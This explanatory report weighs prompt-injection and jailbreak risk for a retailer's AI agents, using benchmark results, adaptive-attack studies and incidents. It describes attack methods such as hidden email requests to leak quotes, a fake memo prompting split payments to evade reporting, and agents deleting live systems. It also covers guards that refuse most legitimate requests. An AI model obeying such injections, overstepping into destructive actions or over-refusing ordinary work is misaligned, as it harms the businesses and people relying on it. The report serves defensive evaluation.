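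An external limit could have prevented the PocketOS deletion or made it harmless. A token that worked only for domains would not have let the agent delete storage. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but it carried out deletions requested by software immediately. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data and has since extended the delay to requests from software.

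Sandboxes may help in the same way. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, found that every reported GPT-5.6 deletion happened with full access and with both the sandbox and approval prompts switched off. This is consistent with sandboxes helping, but the reports are few and don't show how many people used each setting.

Matching the agent's permissions to the user's is not always enough. In December 2025, Amazon's coding tool Kiro reportedly caused a 13-hour outage when it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" while working on a live system (The Decoder, *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*). Amazon disputes this, blaming misconfigured access controls and saying that the interruption affected one service in one region (Engadget, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*).

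The accounts agree on more than Amazon's denial suggests. *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, a thread that reproduces the original newspaper report, says that the tool had the same permissions as the engineer, and that these were broader than expected. The engineer also didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. An experienced engineer who can delete a live system may rarely do so, but an agent with the same permissions may delete it on a bad guess. The agent should therefore have at most the user's permissions, and fewer where the task allows.

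### One assistant in two versions

The first version of the retailer's purchasing assistant reads only stock, sales and price records that the company wrote. The second also reads suppliers' emails to learn of late deliveries and price changes. Both versions have the same users, permissions and order limits. The retailer now runs GPT-5.5 and is considering switching to Qwen hardened with SecPO.

The assumptions are again 100,000 tasks a year and a cost of $5 for each failed task. The gap measured on AgentDyn was almost 12 percentage points, so switching to the hardened model would cause 11,600 more tasks to fail each year, at a cost of $58,000. In DTaP, 20.8% of the difficult attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 7.6% against the hardened Qwen, so switching would prevent 13.2 successes in every 100 attacks. The models ran in different frameworks, so these figures only illustrate the method.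 The number of attacks is also assumed to be one a year in the first version, perhaps from an angry employee or a stolen account, and one in every 1,000 tasks in the second.

| | Company records only | With outside email |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks through content each year | 1 | 100 |
| Successes prevented by the switch | 0.13 | 13.2 |
| The switch pays if a success costs more than | $440,000 | $4,400 |
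| The same, if a safeguard already stops 90% of the attacks the model obeys | $4.4 million | $44,000 |

For the first version, the retailer should keep GPT-5.5. With limits on order size and a list of approved suppliers, one bad order is unlikely to cost $440,000. Spending on access controls, logs and a way to cancel orders will protect the retailer better than a security-hardened model would, because those measures also cover dishonest staff and the model's own mistakes.

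For the second version, whether to switch depends on what the safeguard misses. A false order for $50,000 of stock would justify the switch if there were no safeguard, but the order limits can stop it. A supplier's email could instead contain a hidden request to put the lowest competing quote in the comments of the next order. The buyer is allowed to see every quote, the supplier is on the approved list, and the amount is normal. A safeguard that checks only those details stops none of these attacks, so the $4,400 threshold applies. If a leaked quote weakens the retailer's position in a large contract, the loss could easily exceed that threshold, making the hardened model worth its cost.

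The retailer could change the safeguard before it changes the model. If the ordering software fills in the comments from a fixed list, the quote can't leak through them. The assistant could also read each supplier's mail in a session that has no access to other suppliers' quotes, though it then couldn't make some comparisons that buyers would like. If neither change is practical, the retailer still has reason to harden the model. That reason is stronger if it already runs Qwen, since SecPO would then add protection with no measured loss of utility.

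The first version keeps its advantage only while the company writes everything the model reads. Suppliers often write the product descriptions in a retailer's database, and buyers paste emails into order notes. The retailer should check who fills in each field before treating its own records as safe.

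## Choosing when users or content may be hostile

Suppose the retailer opens its refund assistant to the public and also gives its buyers an agent that reads suppliers' and competitors' websites. Anonymous users may try to talk the refund assistant into breaking its rules. The browsing agent has honest users, but strangers write almost everything it reads. Both settings are adversarial, but they require different kinds of resistance, and a model can have one kind without the other.

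### Hostile users and hostile pages

The refund assistant has to rank the retailer's instructions above the user's, which instruction-hierarchy training aims to teach. It also has to refuse dangerous requests that have nothing to do with refunds, because people looking for such help can try any free chatbot, including this one. Training such as SecPO meets neither need, since it teaches the model to treat the user's instructions as legitimate. It suits the browsing agent, which should do what the buyer asks and ignore commands in the pages it reads.

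In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured how well models resist direct attacks, for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. They combined 67 jailbreak techniques, such as inventing a persona or encoding the request, into 1,000 random jailbreaks and 500 designed by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas of misuse, ranging from chemical weapons to cyberattacks.

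| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert ones |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5, which the retailer uses, also had none. These attacks were all static, so a score of zero doesn't rule out a jailbreak developed for a particular model. The results also reflect any filters the provider runs around the model. A newer version isn't always safer, since Grok 4.5 had more universal jailbreaks than Grok 4.3 in the random search.

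Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well on the leaderboard, but Fable 5 resisted indirect prompt injection better. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives 2.8% for Fable 5 on the same test. A buyer who used the leaderboard to choose a model for a browsing agent would have missed this sevenfold difference.

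### Injections on the public web

Google looked for real prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots hold two to three billion web pages. It first searched for familiar phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. It then used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage was out of place on its page, and people checked the results. These later steps were needed because most of the raw matches came from articles about prompt injection.

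Many of the real injections were pranks, such as telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Others asked assistants to promote the site owner's business or tried to keep assistants off the site. One sent assistants to a page that streams text forever. A few tried to steal data or delete the user's files, but most of these looked like experiments by individual site owners, and Google saw no significant number of advanced attacks.

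The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts with that figure, so the increase may have started from a very small base. The archive also leaves out most social media, and a search for familiar phrases can miss the unusual wording a careful attacker would choose.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. Most of the injections came from a few templates, and about 70% were in parts of the page that browsers never display. The targets included customer-support agents and hiring systems.

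The same researchers ran 5,200 controlled tests on 13 models. The models complied up to 8% of the time, with the highest rates among smaller models that received the page as plain text. Compliance was lower when the input preserved the page's structure, probably because the model could then distinguish a hidden comment from the main text. An agent framework that converts pages to plain text may therefore remove some protection.

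These studies suggest that an agent reading random pages will rarely meet an injection, and that most will be crude. But an attacker who wants to influence the retailer's buyers won't choose pages at random, and can put an injection in a product review or a supplier's catalogue. Neither study covered email or public chat windows, so the retailer has to estimate the attack rate for those itself.

### What a hardened model can stop that a rule can't

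The case for a hardened model gets stronger as attacks become more frequent. In the earlier Meta-SecAlign example, if attackers target one task in 100 instead of one in 1,000, hardening is worthwhile when a successful attack costs more than $43, down from $430. A mailbox that attracts fraudsters could plausibly be attacked that often, but web pages in general are attacked far less often.

Some injections also cause harm that passes every check, such as an undeserved refund within the cap. A supplier's page might tell the browsing agent to describe the supplier's coffee machines as the best value. The model's own resistance may be the only defense against such attacks.

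A model's resistance to an injection depends on what the injection asks for. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, had five models turn industrial documents into compliance records, such as a hazard summary based on a supplier's safety data sheet. They hid some injections in the source document and added others to the end of the request. The most resistant model, a version of Claude Sonnet, obeyed the injection in 10.7% of trials overall. It almost never obeyed orders to abandon its instructions or leak information, but it obeyed 45% of orders to change a fact. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, obeyed every order to change a fact.

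Watson and colleagues suggest that such an order looks like an ordinary correction. A person might well tell an assistant that the weight limit in a data sheet is wrong and should be 50 kg. They recommend checking the output against a second source. For a buyer, this means hardening is worth having where the harm is only text, but important facts still need a check that doesn't depend on the model.

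### Defences against attackers who adapt

Most published defences have performed much better in their developers' tests than against attackers who prepared for them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. These were special prompts such as Spotlighting, extra training such as StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, filters such as PIGuard, and methods that plant a secret in the input to detect tampering.

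The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence. They used calculations on the model's internals, reinforcement learning, and automated searches in which a language model proposes new wordings and keeps those that come closest to working. They also held a prize contest where about 500 people attacked the defences by hand. In the original evaluations, most of the 12 defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and the human attackers beat every defence they faced.

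This is strong evidence against relying on a hardened model alone, and the SecPO team's later tests of Meta-SecAlign support the same conclusion. The evidence against relying on a filter is equally strong, even though a filter sits outside the model. None of the 12 defences set fixed limits on what an agent may do, so the study doesn't show that an attacker can make a payment system exceed its cap.

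The attackers in the adaptive tests had advantages that many real attackers lack. Anthropic notes that a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Someone who emails a support mailbox may never learn what the assistant did with the message. In a public chat window, the attacker sees every answer immediately and can return under another name. The adaptive results are therefore a better guide to the public refund assistant than to the browsing agent.

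### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k attempts fail. An attack that works 1% of the time would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

Real attempts don't follow this formula closely. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, the formula gives an 86% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and nearly 100% in 200, but the measured rate within 200 attempts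 was 78.6%. Added safeguards reduced it to 57.1%.

The formula fails because attempts on the same scenario share the same task, tools and place for the hidden text. Some scenarios are easy to attack and others are almost impossible. If attacks always worked on half of the scenarios and never on the other half, the success rate would be 50% whether the attacker made one attempt or a thousand. The 78.6% figure matches 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios, so the attacker probably succeeded on 11 scenarios and never on the other three.

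The table compares the formula with other measurements. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Like the figures for Opus 4.6, they are now mainly of historical interest.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |
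| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The last row covers one scenario out of 14. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in that scenario, so the success rate there was about 7.5% per attempt. A company with a similar set-up would face a 54% chance of at least one successful attack within ten attempts, while a company whose set-up resembled any of the other 13 scenarios might never suffer one. The retailer can't tell from published averages which of these cases applies to it.

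The average is useful for estimating the total number of successful attacks across many different deployments, because the total doesn't depend on how the successes cluster. It is a poor guide to one deployment facing one persistent attacker. The formula can also give too low a figure if the attacker learns from each failure, since later attempts are then more likely to work. On a public service, a user who finds a wording that works can also publish it.

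### Developers' figures in 2026

Anthropic publishes results from Gray Swan's test for its own models and some competitors'. Gray Swan built the test with British and American government institutes and several AI developers, using attacks from public contests that had worked on several models. The attacks are designed to steal data, destroy it, take over a system or make unintended payments.

The version in the July card had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, uses 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts.

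| Model | July version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – |

The rate for Opus 5 more than doubled in under six weeks, most likely because the test gained new attacks. A buyer who wrote 2.0% into a risk assessment in July would already have needed to revise it.

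Anthropic ran its models without its safeguards against prompt injection, but in September it left on the filters that block dangerous cyber and biology requests. These filters redirected 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The attack success rate was about the same for both models. Competitors' models ran through public services, which may include other safeguards. In the September test, most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through graphical interfaces, where the success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%. It was 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for ordinary tool use, the setting most like the retailer's mailbox.

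These attacks were fixed. Anthropic also reports tests with attacks aimed more closely at its own models, and the ranking changes considerably. In the coding test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones. In the browser test, attackers had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, using injections written by professional testers. The table counts the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

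| Test | Model | No added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, September | Fable 5.1 | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, September | Opus 5 | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Coding, September | Sonnet 5 | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Graphical interface, July | Opus 5 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, July | Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Browser, July | Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

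A low attack success rate on one prompt injection test is not enough to choose a model for different work. Fable 5.1 had the best result on the fixed attacks and the worst of these three models in the coding test. Mythos 5 also did well on the fixed attacks in July, with a 2.6% attack success rate within 15 attempts, yet the browser attacks succeeded against it in more than half of the scenarios. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 13 coding scenarios in the July card and 27 in the September card, perhaps because Gray Swan had improved its attacker.

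The coding and graphical-interface tests used probes as safeguards, which check tool results for apparent injected instructions before the model acts on them. The browser test used Auto Mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Auto Mode cut the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded against Mythos 5 from 71 to zero, whereas switching to Opus 5 without Auto Mode would still have left 11. In the graphical-interface test, one scenario succeeded against Opus 5 both with and without the probes.

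The zero result is less conclusive than The Decoder's headline suggests. Anthropic says in the September card that its browser attacks came from testing Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody had revised them against Auto Mode. A test of 129 scenarios is also too small to rule out a low attack success rate.

OpenAI scores its own models differently. The commentator Zvi reports in *GPT 5.5* that GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on OpenAI's prompt injection test and GPT-5.4-Thinking scored 99.8%. He complains that OpenAI doesn't describe what it measured, and he considers 99.8% too high for a realistic test. OpenAI has since reported better resistance for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a buyer can't compare results on OpenAI's tests with Gray Swan's. For any model, the buyer also needs to know who wrote the attacks, how many attempts the attacker had, and which safeguards were on.

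### Whether to rely on the model

Many security practitioners do not count a model's resistance to prompt injection as a security control. Rittenhouse and Johnson say the same about system prompts, and Google assumed in its refund demonstration that the model might obey the attacker. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, says that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in the general case, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that nobody may ever solve the problem completely.

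The argument for model-level defence is that a trained model applies its resistance to every tool and every answer, including in situations nobody wrote a rule for. After training, this resistance also adds little or no overhead to each task, whereas a safeguard such as CaMeL can slow tasks considerably.

Both sides agree that a determined attacker can sometimes fool any current model. The SecPO researchers describe the attacks that still succeed against the models they trained, and Anthropic adds probes and classifiers to its most resistant models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* calls even a 1% attack success rate in an earlier Anthropic test a meaningful risk.

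Willison and Anthropic differ over what to do when no fixed rule can separate a harmful action from a legitimate one. Willison would take away one of the agent's three dangerous abilities. Anthropic sells browser agents that can have all three, and relies on the trained model, the probes and the classifier to keep the attack success rate low. A company that accepts this approach is betting that the remaining attacks will be rare and that it can bear the damage. Willison assumes that attackers will look for the remaining gap and use it repeatedly, so a low average rate doesn't reassure him.

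Protections outside the model also differ in kind, though much of the dispute treats them as one. Auto Mode's classifier checks each tool call, but an attacker may be able to fool it too. Nasr and colleagues beat filters as well as trained models. Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS also mentions, tracks where information came from and enforces fixed rules about where it may go. The practitioners' argument is convincing for controls like FIDES or a refund cap, but it gives little support to a product that only adds a second model.

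The retailer can therefore settle most of the question one outcome at a time. It shouldn't depend on the model to limit the size of a refund, because a fixed rule can do that. For biased recommendations, which no fixed rule can recognise, it has to rely partly on the model, have a person check the answer, or give up the feature.

### A refund assistant open to the public

Suppose the public refund assistant handles 100,000 chats a year, and in 1,000 of them the user tries to get a refund that the retailer's rules forbid. In tests by Guo and colleagues, human attackers got GPT-5-Mini to break a higher-ranking instruction 36.2% of the time before instruction-hierarchy training and 11.8% afterwards. At those rates, and with no safeguard, the retailer would pay 362 false refunds a year without the training and 118 with it. At $149 each, the training would save about $36,000 a year but still leave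 a loss of about $17,600. The loss would grow quickly if a wording that worked spread online.

The retailer can prevent most of these losses in the payment software. Before issuing a refund, the software should require a code sent to the email address on the order and confirm that the order is within the returns period and has not already been refunded. It should return the money only to the original payment method. A stranger without an order then gets nothing, even if the model agrees to every demand. A daily limit on total refunds limits the loss if another attack succeeds. The assistant should be able to read only the order that the user has verified, so that it cannot reveal other customers' details.

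A real customer can still make a false claim, though the retailer could ask for the machine back before paying. Users may also get the assistant to produce offensive or dangerous text. The payment software can't prevent this, so the retailer depends on its provider's training and filters. Timm and colleagues recommend separate filters on a model's input and output, but before adding a filter, the retailer should count how many ordinary complaints it blocks.

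The retailer should keep GPT-5.5 for this assistant. The FAR.AI tests found no universal jailbreaks for the model, and the payment rules cover the financial loss. Switching to Qwen hardened with SecPO would lose almost 12 points of utility on AgentDyn. It would add protection against a type of attack that hardly applies here, since the assistant reads only the user's messages and the retailer's own order records. If customers can add notes to those records, the retailer should leave the notes out of the model's input.

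### An agent that browses the web

The buyers' agent also does 100,000 tasks a year and reads 20 pages for each. If one page in 100,000 contains an injection, as Khodayari and colleagues found across the web, the agent will encounter one in about 20 tasks a year.

The retailer is considering a switch from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 5. In the July version of Gray Swan's test, a single attack attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2% against Opus 5. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts at almost the same rate against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so this example uses 3.1% for GPT-5.5 too. The switch would prevent 2.9 successful attacks per 100 attempts. On AgentDyn, Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the legitimate tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. At $5 per failed task, that difference would cost $66,500 a year.

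| | Ordinary web pages | Attackers target the buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that meet an injection | 20 a year | 1,000 a year |
| Successes the switch prevents | 0.58 a year | 29 a year |
| The switch pays if a success costs more than | $115,000 | $2,300 |

The utility gap is only eight of AgentDyn's 60 tasks. Many AgentDyn tasks require the agent to follow instructions in what it reads, which a price comparison rarely does. If Opus 5 does as well as GPT-5.5 on the buyers' own tasks and costs no more to run, it is the better choice at any attack rate because it is more resistant.

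The loss from a successful attack depends on what the agent can do. In the simplest version, the agent has no passwords, can't see the retailer's own data, and only writes a comparison for a buyer to read. The worst likely result is a biased or false comparison. Ordinary software can fetch each price again and check it against the agent's figure, and the buyer can open the page before ordering. One bad comparison is unlikely to cost $115,000, so the retailer should keep the model that does the work best.

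A version of the agent with more access logs in to suppliers' sites, sees confidential quotes and places orders. A prompt injection can then send one supplier's quote to another or order unwanted stock, and attackers now have a reason to target the buyers. As with the purchasing assistant, order limits and a list of approved suppliers restrict losses from unwanted orders. A separate session for each supplier can protect the quotes.

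If the buyers need all the quotes in one session, fixed rules can't fully protect the quotes, because typing text into a supplier's site is part of the job. The retailer should then use both the more resistant model and a check on outgoing actions. Auto Mode's results suggest such a check can add a great deal of protection, though the retailer would have to test it on attacks written for its own agent. A leaked quote on a large contract could easily cost more than $2,300, which would justify switching models even with the full loss of utility. If the check already stops 90% of the attacks that the model obeys, the threshold rises to about $23,000, and the decision depends on the size of the contracts.

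## Choosing when a failure is costly or cannot be undone

The retailer next wants an agent that would pay suppliers from an account holding $3 million. It would survive a leaked quote or a false refund, but it might not survive a failure of this agent. To judge that risk, it needs to know each failure's severity (how much harm it does), its reversibility (how much of that harm the retailer can undo) and how soon someone would notice it.

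How costly a failure is and whether it can be undone can vary separately. Suppose an attacker gets the agent to change a supplier's bank details in the retailer's records. The change costs nothing at first and takes a minute to correct. But if the retailer pays that supplier $20,000 a week and the supplier complains only after five weeks, the attacker has received $100,000, and the bank may recover little of it. By contrast, the retailer can't recall a leaked payroll file even if someone notices the leak within seconds.

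### Lowering the chance of a loss and limiting its size

Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that an attack empties the account. The average loss is $3,000 a year, the same as from 30 false refunds of $100. The retailer would barely notice the refunds, but losing the whole account could close the business. Over ten years, the chance of such an attack is about 1%.

The table compares two ways to reduce the risk. The first is a model that obeys a tenth as many attacks. The second is a bank limit of $50,000 a day, with an employee who checks the account daily and can stop further payments.

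| Protection | Chance per year | Largest loss | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 in 1,000 | $3 million | $3,000 |
| More resistant model | 1 in 10,000 | $3 million | $300 |
| Daily limit | 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | $50 |
| Both | 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | $5 |

The daily limit also protects the retailer if it underestimates the risk, since nobody can measure the chance of such a rare event with much confidence. If the true chance is 1 in 10 a year, the retailer with the limit loses $50,000 every ten years on average and stays in business.

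The retailer needs limits on the daily total and on the total to each recipient, as well as on each payment. In one attack from the DTaP benchmark cited earlier (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*), the attacker used a fake memo to tell a financial agent that PayPal allowed at most $9,500 per transaction. The agent split $57,000 into payments below $10,000, a way to evade American reporting rules, as if it were following company policy. A cap of $10,000 per payment would have allowed all of them.

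Delaying a payment makes it reversible for a while. The retailer could hold the first payment to any new bank account for two days, but this helps only if someone checks the held payments in that time. Other steps can be designed to be reversible, such as adding payments to a batch that the bank releases in the evening, or marking a record as deleted while the software keeps a copy. For private data, the nearest equivalent is a limit on how many records the agent can read in one session.

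### What the finance tests measured

In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 31 simulated financial workplaces, including loan approval, insurance claims and cross-border payments. Each has a database that the agent can change, permission checks and an audit log. They defined 107 weaknesses based on real regulatory violations, such as bypassed authorisation checks and fraudulent approvals. They attacked each weakness in eight styles, for a total of 856 attacks, and added 107 legitimate requests. The attacks arrived as user requests, so the test mainly measures resistance to hostile users.

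Average attack success ranged from 6.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50.0% for Qwen3-Max. An attacker who tried all eight styles would have exploited 26.2% of the weaknesses with Haiku and 86.0% with Qwen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a slightly higher average than Haiku, at 7.4%, but a smaller share of its weaknesses could be exploited by at least one style, at 20.6%. Where a single success could be ruinous, this share is a better guide than the average.

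Attacks on Qwen3-Max succeeded 65.2% of the time in insurance and 41.3% in lending. Yang and colleagues suggest that the rates differ because lending follows numerical thresholds, while insurance involves exceptions and urgent claims that give an attacker more opportunities. They concede that their success rate counts every attack equally, regardless of the harm it would do.

The finance part of DTaP tested agents on simulated share trading, email and payments, with 200 legitimate tasks, 200 direct attacks and 200 indirect attacks.

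| Model and framework | Legitimate tasks completed | Direct attack success | Indirect attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI Agents SDK | 97.7% | 51.5% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenClaw | 92.8% | 26.0% | 26.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 97.1% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 92.9% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI Agents SDK | 12.8% | 37.8% | 33.6% |

GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did almost equally well on legitimate tasks in their first settings, but GPT-5.2 carried out far more attacks. A trial on legitimate tasks would not have revealed this difference. Low ability does not protect an agent either, since GPT-OSS-120B failed most of its legitimate tasks but still carried out about a third of the attacks. The developers have since replaced these models. The attack success rates are higher than they would be for a random selection of attacks, because the researchers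 kept only attacks that had worked on a stand-in agent, such as one running GPT-5.1.

The success rates also leave out some harm. Chen and colleagues found that in 25.8% of the failed direct attacks on GPT-5.2, and 38.1% of those on GPT-5.4, the agent had still taken harmful actions before it refused to continue. In one attempt to manipulate a share price, a GPT agent placed six trades and then stopped with a safety warning.

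GPT-5.4 looks like much less of an improvement when these cases are counted. It cut the direct attack success rate from 51.5% to 30.5%, but the share of attacks that led to at least one harmful action, including those that officially failed, fell only from 64% to 57%. Claude Opus 4.6 acted before refusing in just 5.2% of the failed attacks against it. The researchers suspect that some frameworks make the problem more likely by sending several tool calls at once, which gives the model less chance to consider the effect of each.

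Attacks were most successful when they changed one detail of something the user had requested. Attacks that inflated the size of a trade worked 40.7% of the time on average, while those that tried to sell a whole portfolio and send the money away had the lowest success rate, 3.2%. Inflating a trade can also be ruinous if the order is large.

A published loss figure may not measure severity well either. In another DTaP case, a user asked for 200 shares at $167.60, and false reports of a trading halt led the agent to buy 200 shares of a different company at $6.33. The paper counts the $32,254 difference between the two orders as the client's loss, but that money stayed in the client's account. The client could lose at most the $1,266 spent on the wrong shares, plus any gain missed on the right ones. If someone noticed the mistake while the market was open, selling the shares would recover most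 of the $1,266.

### Why two layers can fail together

The usual argument for combining a resistant model with a safeguard is that each covers what the other misses. The daily limit can't prevent a quote from leaking, but the model may refuse to send it. If the model obeys an order to empty the account, the limit still applies.

But a second layer does not always add protection. Moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's framework to OpenClaw roughly halved the success of direct attacks and lowered utility by about five points. Opus 4.6 was no safer in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, and its utility was about four points lower.

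The two layers can also fail for the same reason. In the earlier example, where the model obeyed 2.2% of attacks and the safeguard missed 10%, independent failures gave a combined rate of 0.22%. Now suppose that a fifth of the attacks that the model obeys always get past the safeguard too, because they exploit the same weakness, and that the safeguard misses 10% of the others. The combined rate is:

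2.2% × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.62%

This is nearly three times as high. If the retailer made the safeguard ten times better at catching the other attacks, the rate would fall only to 0.46%. The retailer would gain more by finding out what the two layers have in common.

A safeguard may share an agent's weaknesses if both run on the same model. In *FINHARNESS*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several safeguards on an agent running GPT-4o mini, using 107 attacks and 107 legitimate requests from FinVault. Without a safeguard, 38.3% of the attacks succeeded. That fell to 26.2% when a second copy of GPT-4o mini judged each step, and to 17.8% when the stronger GPT-4o was the judge. GPT-4o may just be a better judge, but a judge that runs on the agent's own model is also likely to fall for some of the same wording.

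Both layers can also be misled by the same information. In the trading-halt case, the attacker placed the same false report on the share's web page, in a news article and in the description of the trading tool, so a second model that checked all three would have found that they agreed. The retailer can avoid this by comparing payments with records that outsiders can't change, such as a supplier list that only two named employees can edit.

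### What FinHarness gained and lost

FinHarness is designed to catch attacks that look harmless at each step. It gives every proposed tool call a risk score and adds up the last five scores. If the total exceeds 1, a stronger model judges the call. FinHarness also shows the agent the warning signs so that the agent can refuse or ask a person.

In one attack, a user pressed the agent to approve a 20-million-yuan invoice for consulting services. Each step scored only 0.22, and a judge that considered the steps separately approved the request. After five steps the total reached 1.10, and the agent passed the case to a person.

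FinHarness reduced attack success from 38.3% to 15.0%, while the share of legitimate requests that the agent approved fell from 41.1% to 39.3%. This small drop in approvals offers limited reassurance, because the agent approved fewer than half of legitimate requests even without FinHarness. A version that used the stronger judge at every step reduced attack success to 8.4% and approvals of legitimate requests to 37.4%.

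On a larger set of 856 attacks, forged documents succeeded 7.1% of the time against FinHarness and 32.1% against the cheap step-by-step judge. FinHarness did worse against direct injection, where the attacker inserts a command. Those attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time, compared with 8.3% against the judge. The gap is only four attacks out of 24, but Jia and colleagues take it seriously and suggest adding a quick check that rejects obvious attacks first. They did not test attackers who knew how the scores worked.

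They also compared checks before and after each action. When GPT-4o judged each action beforehand, 17.8% of attacks succeeded and the agent approved 36.4% of legitimate requests. When it judged afterwards, the agent approved 43.9% of legitimate requests, but 38.3% of attacks succeeded, as many as with no safeguard. A later check may suit an action that the retailer can reverse, such as adding a payment to the evening batch, but a payment that leaves immediately needs the check first.

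### The cost of refusing legitimate work

High stakes also make false blocks more harmful. If an agent wrongly refuses a payment to a supplier, the retailer may owe a late fee or run out of stock. Wrongly refusing to run payroll could leave staff unable to pay their rent.

The earlier break-even points are based on a failed task costing $5, and they rise in proportion to that cost. If high stakes raise the costs of a failed task and a successful attack by the same factor, the best choice doesn't change, so high stakes alone are not a reason to pick the strictest defence.

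One of the strictest guards in the FinHarness study, an adapted version of InferAct, let only 0.9% of attacks succeed, but the agent then approved just 8.4% of legitimate requests. In the FinVault tests, Llama Guard 4 detected 61.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 29.9% of legitimate requests. The older Llama Guard 3 flagged 43.9% of legitimate requests but only 37.4% of attacks, which is worse than flagging requests at random.

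### A medical test and a robot

DTaP also includes simulated medical services, with 642 legitimate tasks, 229 direct attacks and 222 indirect ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in Claude Code, was among the most resistant models in the finance tests, where 5.5% of direct attacks and 7.1% of indirect ones succeeded. In the medical tests, 75.1% of direct attacks and 51.7% of indirect ones succeeded. A hospital that relied on the finance results, or on the model's average across all 14 fields, would have badly underestimated the risk.

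Sonnet 4.5 also completed only 66.4% of the legitimate medical tasks. GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw completed 91.0%, and fewer attacks on it succeeded (30.4% of direct attacks and 19.1% of indirect ones). A hospital choosing between these two would not have to accept weaker security to get better task performance. But nearly a third of the direct attacks on GPT-5.5 still succeeded, so it should not be able to change a prescription without a clinician's approval. The legitimate tasks it failed matter too, because a missed test result can harm a patient even when there is no attack.

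Attacks on robots can cause physical harm, and they have worked on real machines. Another survey titled *SoK*, which covers robots, cites experiments in which researchers got a wheeled Clearpath Jackal and a four-legged Unitree Go2 to carry out harmful actions. Training a model to refuse harmful wording is not enough, because an order can be dangerous even when its wording is harmless. For example, an order to move forward is safe in an open space but dangerous near a cliff or a person (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026, *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*).

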